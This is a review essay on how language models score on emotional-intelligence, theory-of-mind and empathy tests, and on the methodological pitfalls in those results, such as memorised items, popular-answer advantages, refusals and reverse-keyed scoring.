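Schlegel and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and January 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Two of the five tests, including the one with the question about Alfonso, are about understanding emotions. The other three are about handling one's own emotions or someone else's. The answer keys come from experts or from psychological theories, such as theories of conflict management. The human scores come from earlier studies by the tests' developers, mostly with students.

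| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding | The emotion someone most likely feels | 78% | 60% |
| Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test | The two emotions that best fit a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Situational Test of Emotion Management | The most effective action for someone who is upset | 78% | 52% |
| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, regulation | Two thoughts the test-taker would have in an upsetting situation at work | 86% | 56% |
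| Geneva Emotional Competence Test, management | What the test-taker would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% |

Overall, the models averaged 81 per cent and people averaged 56. The weakest model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76 per cent. The size of the lead depends partly on which people the models are compared with. In a later part of the research, a new group of 97 people averaged 54 per cent on the same management test, up from the first group's 45. On the regulation and emotion knowledge tests, new groups did about as well as the earlier ones.

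The largest gaps, of 30 percentage points, are on the last two tests in the table, and ability may not explain all of them. These tests ask people what they would think or do, so they may describe their typical behaviour. In one regulation item, a woman has just finished an important project and her boss complains that she neglected everything else. A test taker may know that it would be healthier to think about the client's praise, but lose points by admitting that they would brood about how unfair the boss is.

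People's scores on the regulation test fit this explanation. Each item offers two helpful thoughts and two unhelpful ones, and the test-taker picks two. Of the six possible pairs, one earns a full point, four earn half a point and one earns nothing, so guessing would average 50 per cent. People averaged only 56 per cent, which is surprisingly low if they were all looking for the healthiest answers. Schlegel and colleagues gave the models the original instructions, but summarise those instructions as choosing the correct option. The models also have no working life, and so no habit of brooding at work to report. They may therefore have been showing their maximal performance while some of the people were reporting their typical performance.

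### Tests written by ChatGPT

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. They told it the correct answers to the items it had missed and asked for new items with an answer key, adjusting their prompts until the items had the right form. It produced 105 scenarios. To check that these didn't just reword the originals, they had 434 people rate the similarity of new and original scenarios on a seven-point scale. For 88 per cent of the new scenarios, no original got an average similarity rating of 5 or more.

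In five further studies, 467 people each took one of the original tests, in some cases a short form, and ChatGPT's version of it. They averaged 62 per cent on the originals and 63 per cent on the new versions, and the researchers count the two as equally difficult. But scores on some tests differed widely between versions, in opposite directions. On the Situational Test of Emotion Management, people got 69 per cent of the original items right and 93 per cent of ChatGPT's. On the emotion knowledge test, they got 68 per cent of the originals right and only 47 per cent of the new ones. Very few people chose the keyed answer to several of ChatGPT's new items on this test, either because the items are hard or because ChatGPT's answer key may be wrong.

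People who did well on an original test tended to do well on the new version, with an average correlation of .46. The new versions correlated with other tests of emotional intelligence at .24, compared with .32 for the originals, although this difference could be due to chance. ChatGPT's version of the emotional understanding test was the weakest, with a Cronbach's alpha of .11, which means its items hardly correlated with one another. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-4 can draft items but that researchers still need to test them on people.

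Memorised answers could help a model pass a test, but not write scenarios that people find new and whose scores still correlate with scores on the old ones. The second part of the research is therefore better evidence than the first that ChatGPT-4 had general knowledge about emotions. The researchers make roughly the same claim, saying that its answers are consistent with accurate knowledge but leaving open how it arrives at them.

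### How a score can rise without the inference

A model that saw a test's items in training can score well without making the inference the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that had read Alfonso's question next to its answer could reproduce "relief" without inferring how he feels about his supervisor. The full item lists are public for three of the five tests, and Schlegel and colleagues do not discuss this among their study's limitations. However, the models averaged about 80 per cent both on these three tests and on the other two, one of which is under copyright. People averaged 60 per cent on the three public tests and 51 per cent on the other two, so the models' lead was larger where memorising the items should have been harder. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the tests also differ in their format and questions.

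In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe a related problem they call "training away". A researcher publishes a question that a model gets wrong, the developer trains the model on it, and the model then gets it right without improving at anything else. Writing new questions helps only temporarily if developers can collect the questions researchers submit and train on those too. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, which stay the same after release.

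Surface cues can also give away the answer. In a multiple-choice test, the correct option may share more words with the question than the wrong ones do. General knowledge can provide cues too. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually kept there. Reversing the two locations would reveal this shortcut, because the model would still answer "kitchen" when the correct answer was "bedroom".

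Another way to detect such shortcuts is to ask several questions about the same story. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal, made with a set of stories called ToMi, to count a story as solved only if the model answers every question about it correctly. This is much stricter than scoring each question separately. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of answering each of six questions correctly, it would solve only 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, of the stories. The score of a model that kept track of who knows what should drop much less, because its answers to a story's questions would tend to be right or wrong together.

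Majority scoring also favours a model that can predict the popular answer, and the advantage can be large. In Wilhelm's example of a photograph, the five answers earn .10, .20, .40, .20 and .10 points, which are also the shares of the public who chose them. The average member of the public therefore scores

.10² + .20² + .40² + .20² + .10² = .26

A model that always gave the most popular answer would score .40, about 50% more than the average person. It could beat the average person on a whole test of such items without seeing anything in the faces that the public misses. Language models are well suited to giving the most popular answer because they are pretrained to predict what people write.

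A model could do well on Schlegel and colleagues' tests by giving the most popular human answers, even though the tests don't score answers by popularity. Suppose 45 per cent of people choose the correct action on every item and the rest divide evenly among four wrong ones. The average person scores 45 per cent, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100 per cent. Across 105 items, the models tended to do better where more people had answered correctly, with a correlation of .46. The researchers suggest that models and people use the cues in the stories in similar ways, but models that gave popular answers would also produce a positive correlation. A fairer test would compare the models with both the average person and the most popular human answer to each item.

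### The false-belief debate

The argument about shortcuts began with the false-belief task. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave language models 40 of these tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them for the study, so that they could not have been in the models' training data. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged spontaneously in language models or the tasks do not measure it.

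In 2023 Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied by making small changes to the stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would believe the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would think it was chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually go without keeping track of what Sam could see.

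Ullman also rejected Kosinski's choice between the two conclusions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) explains his view that a test can be valid and still leave room for doubt about a model that passes it. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, give the example of the mirror test, in which an animal or a child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror. If it touches its forehead, researchers infer that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that would be no reason to doubt what the test shows about children.

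The altered stories have problems too. Strachan and colleagues found in 2024 that people also do worse on them, although the models of the time did worse still. Someone might fail the story about the transparent bag because he overlooked the word "transparent", which would show poor attention rather than a poor understanding of minds. Written stories can also mislead in ways that a puppet show would not. One version adds that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. People watching a puppet show would not think about this, but a reader may wonder why the story mentions it and conclude that Sam has only the label to go on. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions to check that the test-taker has understood such details, and testing people on the altered stories instead of assuming they would answer correctly.

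GPT-3.5's failures are weak evidence about more recent models. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and other reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. Because Ullman's stories were public, the researchers wrote a new task for each kind of change he had made. They also gave the models false-belief tasks, Strange Stories and questions about what one character wants another to believe. To earn full marks, a model had to give the right answer for the right reason. Reasoning models handled both the altered stories and changes in the wording of prompts better than other models did.

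De Haan and colleagues doubt that the reasoning models have acquired a new kind of theory of mind. They think the models have become more reliable at finding answers that older models could sometimes find, and they cite research suggesting that this type of training makes models better at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Even if they are right, greater reliability is an important improvement, as it would be for a nurse who used to notice a patient's distress only on good days and now notices it every day.

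More reasoning is not always better, though. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes work by Gong and colleagues (2026), who compared models on three theory-of-mind benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Accuracy tended to fall as the chains of reasoning got longer. The researchers also found that letting a model reason for longer could lower its score and that limiting the length tended to restore it, so the pattern may not arise only because models write more about harder questions. Another team got better results with shorter reasoning by having models list several hypotheses about what a character was thinking and weigh them against what the character did. Nobody has yet established why longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but it may lead a model away from an obvious answer that a little reasoning would have been enough to reach, such as one that depends on a bag being transparent.

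### Human-like answers or human-like computation

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of what it means to have a theory of mind. When people see someone act, they infer a mental state that would explain the action. If *A* is the action, *M* the mental state and *f* whatever goes on in their heads in between, then

*M* = *f*(*A*)

A test can check whether a model arrives at the same *M* as people do, or it can be meant to show whether the model uses the same *f*. Kosinski's tasks check *M*, while Ullman changed those tasks to try to test *f*. Both could therefore be right about the models they tested.

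Hu and colleagues argue that tests should examine the computation behind a model's answers, and they compare theory of mind to multiplication. A program could look up the answers to multiplication problems in a table, and someone could add the right answer whenever it got one wrong. Its scores would keep rising, but it would still be unable to multiply, and it would fail on the next pair of numbers missing from the table. Social situations are at least as varied as pairs of numbers, so no list of test items could cover them all.

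One difficulty with this proposal is that psychologists do not agree on how people infer mental states. Hu and colleagues mention three possibilities. People may have a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and reason backwards from an action to its causes. They may imagine what would make them act that way themselves. Or they may go directly from visible features, such as a frown, to a mental state. Without knowing which is right, it is hard to say whether a model does the same.

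Their practical suggestion avoids some of this difficulty by testing whether a model has learned a principle. For example, people expect others to take the easiest route to a goal. In a benchmark called AGENT, a model can learn from scenes in which a character crosses a pit by a bridge instead of walking around it. The test then shows a character facing a barrier with a hole in it. A model that has learned about effort should predict that the character will go through the hole, while one that has learned only about bridges and pits should fail. The test still measures only answers, but its questions are designed so that a lookup table would get them wrong.

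Other researchers care less about the computation. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that an ability should be defined by the problem it solves, and that it makes no practical difference whether a model has an explicit theory of other minds. De Haan and colleagues likewise make no distinction between having a skill and acting as if one had it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, question whether human mind-reading can be separated from the pressures that shaped it, such as the need for trust and the risk of ostracism. They suggest that AI may not need to imitate human mind-reading.

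Researchers who want to use language models to study the human mind need to know whether the models work the way the mind does. People who want to know whether a chatbot will understand a worried customer care about this mainly because it helps predict when the chatbot will fail. A method quite unlike the human one would be good enough for them if it worked in new situations. Both groups therefore need to know how the model performs on problems that differ from anything it was trained on.

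### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In most of the tests so far, the test-taker reads about other people and answers questions. Riemer and colleagues distinguish "literal theory of mind", the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional theory of mind", the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a partner. Psychologists seldom need to test the two separately in people, because someone who realises that her opponent in rock, paper, scissors always plays rock will start playing paper.

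Riemer and colleagues measured prediction by how often a model correctly named its partner's next move. They measured adaptation by regret, which is the number of points a player loses by not playing the best possible strategy. If *r\*ₜ* is what the best strategy would earn in round *t* and *rₜ* is what the player earned, then over *T* rounds

regret = Σ (*r\*ₜ* − *rₜ*), summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

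In their version of the game, a win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best strategy earns 1 point per round. If a player instead chooses each move equally often, she wins, ties and loses a third of the time each. She earns 0 points on average, so her regret is 1 point per round.

The researchers had several older models play 100 rounds against opponents who never changed their move. The largest chat version of Llama 2, released by Meta in 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its regret was .86 per round, not much better than choosing at random. If it had played the move that beat its prediction, its regret would have been .12. Choosing all three moves equally often is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit it, but it works poorly against someone who only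 plays rock.

Llama 2 may still have been able to use its predictions. The researchers asked for the prediction and the move in separate prompts, so the model may not have considered its opponent when it chose. It had the information needed to win but did not use it unprompted, like Ruth on a shift when she isn't trying to read her patients. Post-training seemed to make some difference. At all three sizes, the chat version predicted slightly worse than the version without that training but played slightly better.

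Newer models have shown similar gaps. *DialToM* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks, SimpleToM and RecToM, on which leading models can identify what someone knows or wants but have trouble predicting what the person will do as a result. A model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know the milk in her basket is sour, but still predict that she will put it back. This failure differs from Llama 2's because the model only has to predict someone else's action, not act itself. It is also more puzzling, because psychologists designed the false-belief task around this step from what a person believes to what she will do.

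Games test the model's own actions more directly. Decrypto is a word-guessing game for several players, with versions of classic psychology experiments built into it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, language models did worse at it than people and simple programs that only compare how words are used. Reasoning models did worse than older models without reasoning training, the opposite of what de Haan and colleagues found with short stories. Unlike a story, which gives the model all the facts and one question, a game requires the model to work out which facts about its partners matter.

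These results make it hard to accept Schlegel and colleagues' suggestion that systems like ChatGPT-4 can deliver maximal performance "in every interaction". They contrast this with people's emotional skills, which they say vary with mood and tiredness. The models in their study gave consistent answers when they took the same test repeatedly, but the prompt specified that they had to choose the correct answer. A model may not use the same knowledge when it has to decide what to do in a conversation or a game. The games and benchmarks mostly tested models that newer ones have since replaced, so the size of the gap may have changed.

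### FACET, a test made for models

Most of the tests above were made for people or modeled on tests made for people. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed one for language models, the Functional Affective Competence and Empathy Test (FACET), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. FACET builds on the same theory of emotional abilities as the MSCEIT and has 480 items, each in English and Chinese. A GPT model drafted many of the items from templates and examples written by psychologists, who then revised the drafts and discarded implausible or unclear ones.

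Experts set right answers for 300 of the 480 items. The models have to identify emotions that people express openly or hide, predict how someone will feel, choose the best response to a social dilemma, and judge how serious a person's suicide risk is. In one item about a hidden emotion, Mary discovers that her husband is deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that the two of them seem to be having a lovely chat and asks if she should leave them to it. The keyed answer is dissatisfaction or anger.

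In the rest of the test, models reply to people who describe a problem. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares two replies at a time and picks the better one. The researchers turn these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points when they win and lose points when they lose. The table shows the results for nine models from 2025.

| Model | Right answers, English | Rating of replies, English | Right answers, Chinese | Rating of replies, Chinese |
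|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 | 64% | 1088 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 | 63% | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 | 58% | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1080 | 54% | 1252 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 | 58% | 975 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1263 | 52% | 1214 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1164 | 56% | 1054 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1150 | 47% | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 891 | 47% | 996 |

The models that gave the most correct answers did not write the best replies. GPT-5 ranked second for correct answers in both languages, but its replies ranked eighth in English and last in Chinese. Excluding draws, its English replies won only 1.4 per cent of comparisons with Kimi K2's. Across all nine models, the two rankings correlate at about −.3 in each language, but nine models are too few to distinguish this from no correlation.

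No model got more than 38 per cent of FACET's hidden emotions right in English. Older models scored 81 per cent on Schlegel and colleagues' tests, but the formats are very different. Many FACET items require the model to choose from 62 emotions instead of five answers, and give no credit for a near miss. Without scores from people on the same items, there is no way to know whether the models did badly, since people might also choose a different emotion from the hidden one.

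Some of the answer keys are also open to dispute. In one dilemma, a best man has seen the groom behaving promiscuously at his bachelor party, but doesn't know what the couple have agreed about such behavior. The day before the wedding, the bride asks him if he noticed anything unusual. The keyed answer is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she still has serious doubts. Telling her to talk to the groom gets no credit, though it also avoids accusing him and many sensible people would prefer it. A model may lose this point because its advice differs from the experts', even if it understands the bride.

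The ratings of the replies depend on Gemini's preferences. Lv and colleagues chose it as the judge after comparing several models with professional counsellors, and they hid which model had written each reply. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies much, since they came third in Chinese and seventh in English. But it could still share preferences with some of the other models. The researchers also made it harder for long replies to win, which would disadvantage a model that tends to give detailed advice.

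GPT-5 seems to be such a model. In one conversation, a woman has cooked a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late without a present, although he had recently reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. Doubao's reply addressed the contrast between the two occasions and how much it must have hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered several ways to raise the matter with her husband. GPT-5's rating shows that the judge preferred other replies, but not whether it could have written one like Doubao's if the woman had asked it just to listen.

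## Language models on empathy questionnaires

FACET tests whether a language model can work out how Mary feels when her husband deletes his messages. On an empathy questionnaire, the model instead answers questions about itself, such as how often it becomes irritated when someone cries. Models usually score as less empathetic than people on these questionnaires, but their scores depend so much on how researchers ask the questions and add up the answers that a low score can mean several different things.

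### People played by GPT-4 and Llama 3

Yu and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?*, gave Davis's Interpersonal Reactivity Index and the Basic Empathy Scale to GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They wanted to know whether the items group together in models as they do in people, and how high the models score. The models answered as simulated characters. Researchers often create such characters by putting a short self-description, such as "I love to hike", before the questions and changing it for each participant.

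GPT-4's answers showed the same dimensions of empathy as people's, but it scored significantly lower on both cognitive and affective empathy. Llama 3's answers did not show these dimensions, which makes its scores hard to interpret. If answers to the cognitive empathy items don't rise and fall together, a researcher has little reason to treat their total as a measure of cognitive empathy.

The researchers describe the scores as measures of "empathy abilities", but both questionnaires measure self-reported traits and have no answer key. Even a person's low score would be poor evidence of low ability, because people's self-ratings barely correlate with their test performance. Here, GPT-4 also answered as characters rather than as itself. If its characters score below real people, GPT-4 may imagine people as less empathetic than they say they are, or the prompts may have asked for unusually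 cold characters.

GPT-4's success in reproducing the dimensions is, if anything, better evidence of an ability than its scores are. To reproduce them, it had to predict which statements the same person would tend to agree with, and that prediction can be right or wrong. Psychologists have published a great deal about how the items of Davis's index group together, which may have helped it.

The choice of words can affect how developers train models. Yu and colleagues recommend further development and fine-tuning to improve models' empathy abilities, but training a model to score higher on these questionnaires could easily produce one that claims more empathy without understanding people any better.

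### Eleven models on four tests

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave the same models both ability and trait measures. Between June and November 2024 they tested eleven models, from TinyLlama, with about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to GPT-4o. All eleven took a version of the Strange Stories, the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding and the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. The three that could process images also named emotions in 48 photographs of eyes.

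| Model | Stories (0 to 4) | Emotional understanding | Eyes | Toronto (0 to 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 80% | 83% | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.00 | 73% | 40% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.00 | 71% | 47% | 12 |
| Copilot | 3.50 | 59% | – | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.13 | 59% | – | 9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 3.00 | 53% | – | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.88 | 54% | – | 0 |
| Gemma 7B | 1.50 | 48% | – | 6 |
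| Falcon 7B | 1.00 | 15% | – | 1 |
| Phi-2 | 0.63 | 21% | – | 0 |
| TinyLlama | 0.38 | 24% | – | 0 |
| People | 2.51 | 71% | 67% | about 44.5 |

The researchers conclude that large models consistently outperform people at cognitive empathy and fall well short of them in affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. The human scores in the story column come from British eight-year-olds, the highest-scoring of several groups of children from Britain, Pakistan, China and Australia. Three models earned full marks on stories about white lies and double bluffs, but this shows only that they beat primary-school children. Healthy adults might also have come close to full marks.

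The other two tests have adult comparison groups, and the models' lead is much smaller. On emotional understanding, GPT-4o clearly outscored 118 psychology students in Sydney, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored two points higher than they did, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them, and Copilot scored well below them. On the photographs, GPT-4o scored higher than 200 master's students in Milan, but not significantly. The other two models did much worse; Gemini recognised only 6 per cent of the happy eyes.

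The gap between models and people looks much larger in the Toronto scores. GPT-4o scored 14, five models scored 0, and students averaged about 44.5. Even a group of adolescents whom the researchers label as having maladaptive behaviour averaged 40.5.

### What a total of zero could mean

Eight of the 16 Toronto items are reverse-keyed, so a respondent who gives the same answer to every item scores 32. To score 0, a respondent has to answer "never" to all eight ordinary items, such as enjoying making others feel better, and "always" to all eight reverse-keyed ones, such as being irritated when someone cries.

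TinyLlama's score of 0 on the Toronto questionnaire is hard to believe. To get it, the model would have had to choose the least empathic answer to every item, which requires distinguishing items that describe empathy from items that describe a lack of it. Yet it scored only 24 per cent on the test of emotional understanding, where guessing would score about 20 per cent. Someone choosing at random among the five answers to each item would score 0 on the questionnaire about once in 150 billion attempts.

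Two mundane explanations are more plausible. The model may have refused to answer or given answers that weren't on the scale, and the researchers may have counted each missing answer as zero. Alternatively, it may have answered "never" to every item, and the researchers may have added up the answers without reverse-scoring any.

| What the model did | Total with reversal | Total without reversal |
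|---|---|---|
| Gave the most callous answer to every item | 0 | 32 |
| Answered "never" to every item | 32 | 0 |
| Refused every item, at zero points each | 0 | 0 |

The paper's main text does not settle the matter. Williams and Rosman write that they scored responses by established rubrics, which for this questionnaire would include reversal. But they also write that they calculated the score "as the sum of Likert-scale responses across all items", which, taken literally, means no reversal. (A Likert scale is a set of graded answers, such as "never" to "always".) They leave scoring details to a supplement, and the main text does not mention refusals.

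Missing reversal would change GPT-4o's result as well. Let *W* be the sum of its answers to the eight ordinary items and *C* the sum of its answers to the eight reverse-keyed ones, counting "never" as 0 and "always" as 4. The correct total is

total = *W* + (32 − *C*)

If the reported 14 is *W* + *C*, the correct total is between 18 (if all 14 points come from the reverse-keyed items) and 46 (if they all come from the ordinary ones). The students' average falls within that range, so the published total is consistent with GPT-4o describing itself as about as empathetic as a typical student or as much less empathetic. Separate sums for the ordinary and reverse-keyed items would distinguish between these possibilities.

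The low scores look even odder beside an earlier result from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4o. *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe, 2023) reports that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, scored 41 on the Toronto questionnaire, only slightly below the average of 43.6 for male students. ChatGPT did not pick answers from the scale, so three people read its replies and decided which answer each one matched. If a model writes that it has no feelings but would want to help a sad friend, one reader might score the reply as "often" and another as "never". The researchers tried to automate the matching with a program that compares the meanings of sentences, but it matched only 70 of 182 answers correctly.

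ChatGPT's scores on the Toronto questionnaire and Davis's empathic concern subscale also disagreed, although the two measures agree well in people. Schaaff and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored 11 out of 28 on empathic concern, 1.9 standard deviations below the average man, but only 0.3 below on the Toronto questionnaire. This pattern would be possible but unusual in a person. A different test format can produce the opposite conclusion. *Assessing Empathy Capability in Large Language Models: Superior and Balanced Empathy Compared to Humans* used conversations built around scenarios instead of statements about oneself.

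### Refusals

Refusals are common enough to distort scores. In *AIPsychoBench*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) put 777 questions from 21 psychological scales to six models without special instructions. On average, only 70 per cent of the answers were usable, with 64 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the rest were outright refusals, such as saying that an AI assistant cannot attend parties. Others were diplomatic, such as saying that making new friends and talking to old ones are equally valuable.

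If a typical student skipped items on the Toronto questionnaire at GPT-4o's refusal rate, and each skipped item counted as zero, her total would fall from 44.5 to about 28. GPT-4o would need to refuse far more often than that to score 14. It may have done so, since most Toronto items are about feelings, which models are particularly likely to disclaim.

Researchers have to decide how to score unanswered items, and the decision can reverse the result. Suppose a model answers ten of the 16 items and averages 3 points on them. Scoring the other six as zero gives a total of 30, well below the student average, while assuming they would also have averaged 3 points gives 48, which is above it.

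Newer models and stricter instructions seem to have made refusals rarer. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires, one item at a time, and told them to reply with a single whole number. Only 7 per cent of the answers were missing. Requiring a number makes scoring easier, but a model that would otherwise have explained why a question doesn't apply to it has to give a number instead.

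### Agreement and the order of the options

When a model does answer, the number it gives may depend more on the response scale than on the statement. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers gave the models a 50-item personality questionnaire, scored ordinary and reverse-keyed items in the same direction, and subtracted the reverse-keyed average from the ordinary one. The difference averaged close to zero among about a million people. On a five-point scale, it was 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4, which was still larger than the difference for 89 per cent of people.

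Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, extended this to 56 models. Their method separates what a respondent says about the trait from a habit of choosing high or low numbers. If *Rₒ* is the average answer to the ordinary items, *Rᵣ* the average answer to the reverse-keyed items before any reversal, and *m* the midpoint of the scale, then

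trait = *m* + (*Rₒ* − *Rᵣ*)/2

bias = (*Rₒ* + *Rᵣ*)/2 − *m*

On the Toronto scale, where *m* is 2, a model that answers "never" to every item has a trait score of 2, the midpoint, and a bias of −2, the lowest possible. A model that gives the most callous answer to every item has a trait score of 0 and no bias. Given the individual answers, the formulas would distinguish the two explanations of a zero.

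People who choose high numbers on the ordinary items of a personality test tend to choose low numbers on the reverse-keyed items. For agreeableness, the trait closest to empathy among those Meyer and colleagues studied, the correlation was −.69 in people but +.61 in models, so models that agreed more with warm statements also tended to agree more with cold ones. Five models gave the same number for all 300 items. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models and 9 to 16 per cent of those between people.

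These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that a single model's score is almost entirely bias. They are high partly because the models had very similar trait scores, close to the midpoint. More capable models showed less bias. The ten commercial models showed about as much bias as the typical person on agreeableness, but roughly twice as much on openness and extraversion.

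A balanced questionnaire cancels this habit in the total, but the total still doesn't measure the trait. The score moves towards the middle of the scale, which on the Toronto questionnaire looks like a lack of empathy. On the cognitive half of the QCAE, which is far from balanced, a model that always picks the first option would score 73 out of 76 if the options began with "strongly agree" and 22 if they began with "strongly disagree". Researchers can check for this by presenting the options in both orders. Translating the questions from English can also change the scores, by up to 20 per cent on some subscales in a study by Xie and colleagues.

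*MindShift* (2025) takes a more favourable view of questionnaires for models. It concludes that the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire with built-in checks for consistent answering, is valid for language models. When a model failed a consistency check, its other results were also unreliable. When the researchers prompted models to lean towards or away from a trait, the scores of large models moved in the expected direction at least 95 per cent of the time. Empathy questionnaires would benefit from a similar consistency check. The prompting result shows that models understand the items well enough to play a part, but it does not show that their scores without such a prompt describe them.

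### The kind answer and the modest answer

Models also tend to give socially desirable answers. On most questionnaires, the desirable answer is to deny being anxious, lonely or bad-tempered. A model that avoids claiming an inner life will also deny these things, so both tendencies lead to the same answer, which makes it easy to predict.

On an empathy questionnaire, a language model's tendency to give kind answers conflicts with its tendency not to claim feelings. The kind answer to a question about tender feelings for less fortunate people is that one often has them, but a model that has learned not to claim feelings would answer that it never does. A model's score may depend largely on which tendency is stronger.

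Plisiecki and colleagues found evidence of both tendencies. They analysed 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to religion and found that a single dimension, which they call the Pinocchio dimension, accounted for 47 per cent of the differences between models' scores. Of the questionnaires they single out, Davis's index correlated most strongly with it, at .95. To interpret the dimension, they had three psychology students rate about 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end tended to agree with items about inner experience and with socially undesirable items, while models at the other end tended to reject both.

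The label fits only loosely, because the students' ratings explained just 22 per cent of the differences in how strongly items were linked to the dimension. But the correlation of .95 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use Davis's index to rank models by empathy, because the ranking would be nearly the same as one based on the general way models answer questionnaires about mindfulness or self-control.

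### Dimensions that don't reproduce

A questionnaire that works well for one group can be useless for another. Asking whether people own a winter coat might help to measure poverty in Norway, but not in Singapore. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if two respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If the items cluster differently in two groups, the questionnaire lacks this property, and comparing the groups' scores can be misleading.

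Sühr and colleagues tested this with a 60-item personality questionnaire that reliably yields five factors in people. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each complete it 100 times in each of several set-ups, including one with personas. None of the models reproduced the five factors in any set-up. Without personas or some other source of variety, the answers varied too little to analyse.

Plisiecki and colleagues avoided personas by treating each of their 50 models as one respondent. The models' answers to Davis's index, which has four subscales in people, gave only two dimensions. This is weak evidence about the true number of dimensions, because only 41 models answered all 28 items, whereas Davis had more than 1,000 students.

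*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) reports stronger signs of the expected structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The researchers were very cautious in this analysis. They relied on how each trait score correlated with other measures because they did not think conventional factor analysis was an appropriate check.

GPT-4's success on the empathy questionnaires and its failure on the personality questionnaire do not necessarily conflict, since the items and the simulated participants differed. But even a perfect match with the structure of human answers would not show what a model's rating of itself means. The structure shows how the model relates people's answers to one another when it plays 100 people, and how models differ when 50 of them answer as themselves.

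### Three readings of a low affective score

Williams and Rosman take the low Toronto scores as a sign that language models lack genuine emotional experience. One way to check this is to work out what a model with no feelings would score if it answered truthfully. It would earn nothing for the items about getting excited along with others and feeling protective. But it would earn 12 points on three reverse-keyed items, because it is never irritated by tears, need not think it silly to cry out of happiness, and can truthfully say that it doesn't change the subject when someone brings up a problem. It might earn up to eight more for the two items about skill, such as telling when someone is sad.

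If the researchers reversed the items correctly, the scores of 12, 12.5 and 14 for Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o are close to what a model with no feelings would get. The scores of 0 don't fit such a model, because getting a 0 requires answering that it is always irritated when someone cries, and irritation is a feeling.

However, a model would give the same answers if post-training had taught it to say that it has no feelings, whether or not it does. The usual wording of refusals suggests that training plays some part, as does a comparison of two prompts by Plisiecki and colleagues. One prompt left open who was answering, and the other asked for the answers of a typical person. Models gave largely similar answers for a typical person but differed in what they said about themselves. The variation between models was about 61 per cent lower with the second prompt. For an item about almost feeling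 the pain of an unhappy friend, it was 13 times larger with the first prompt than with the second.

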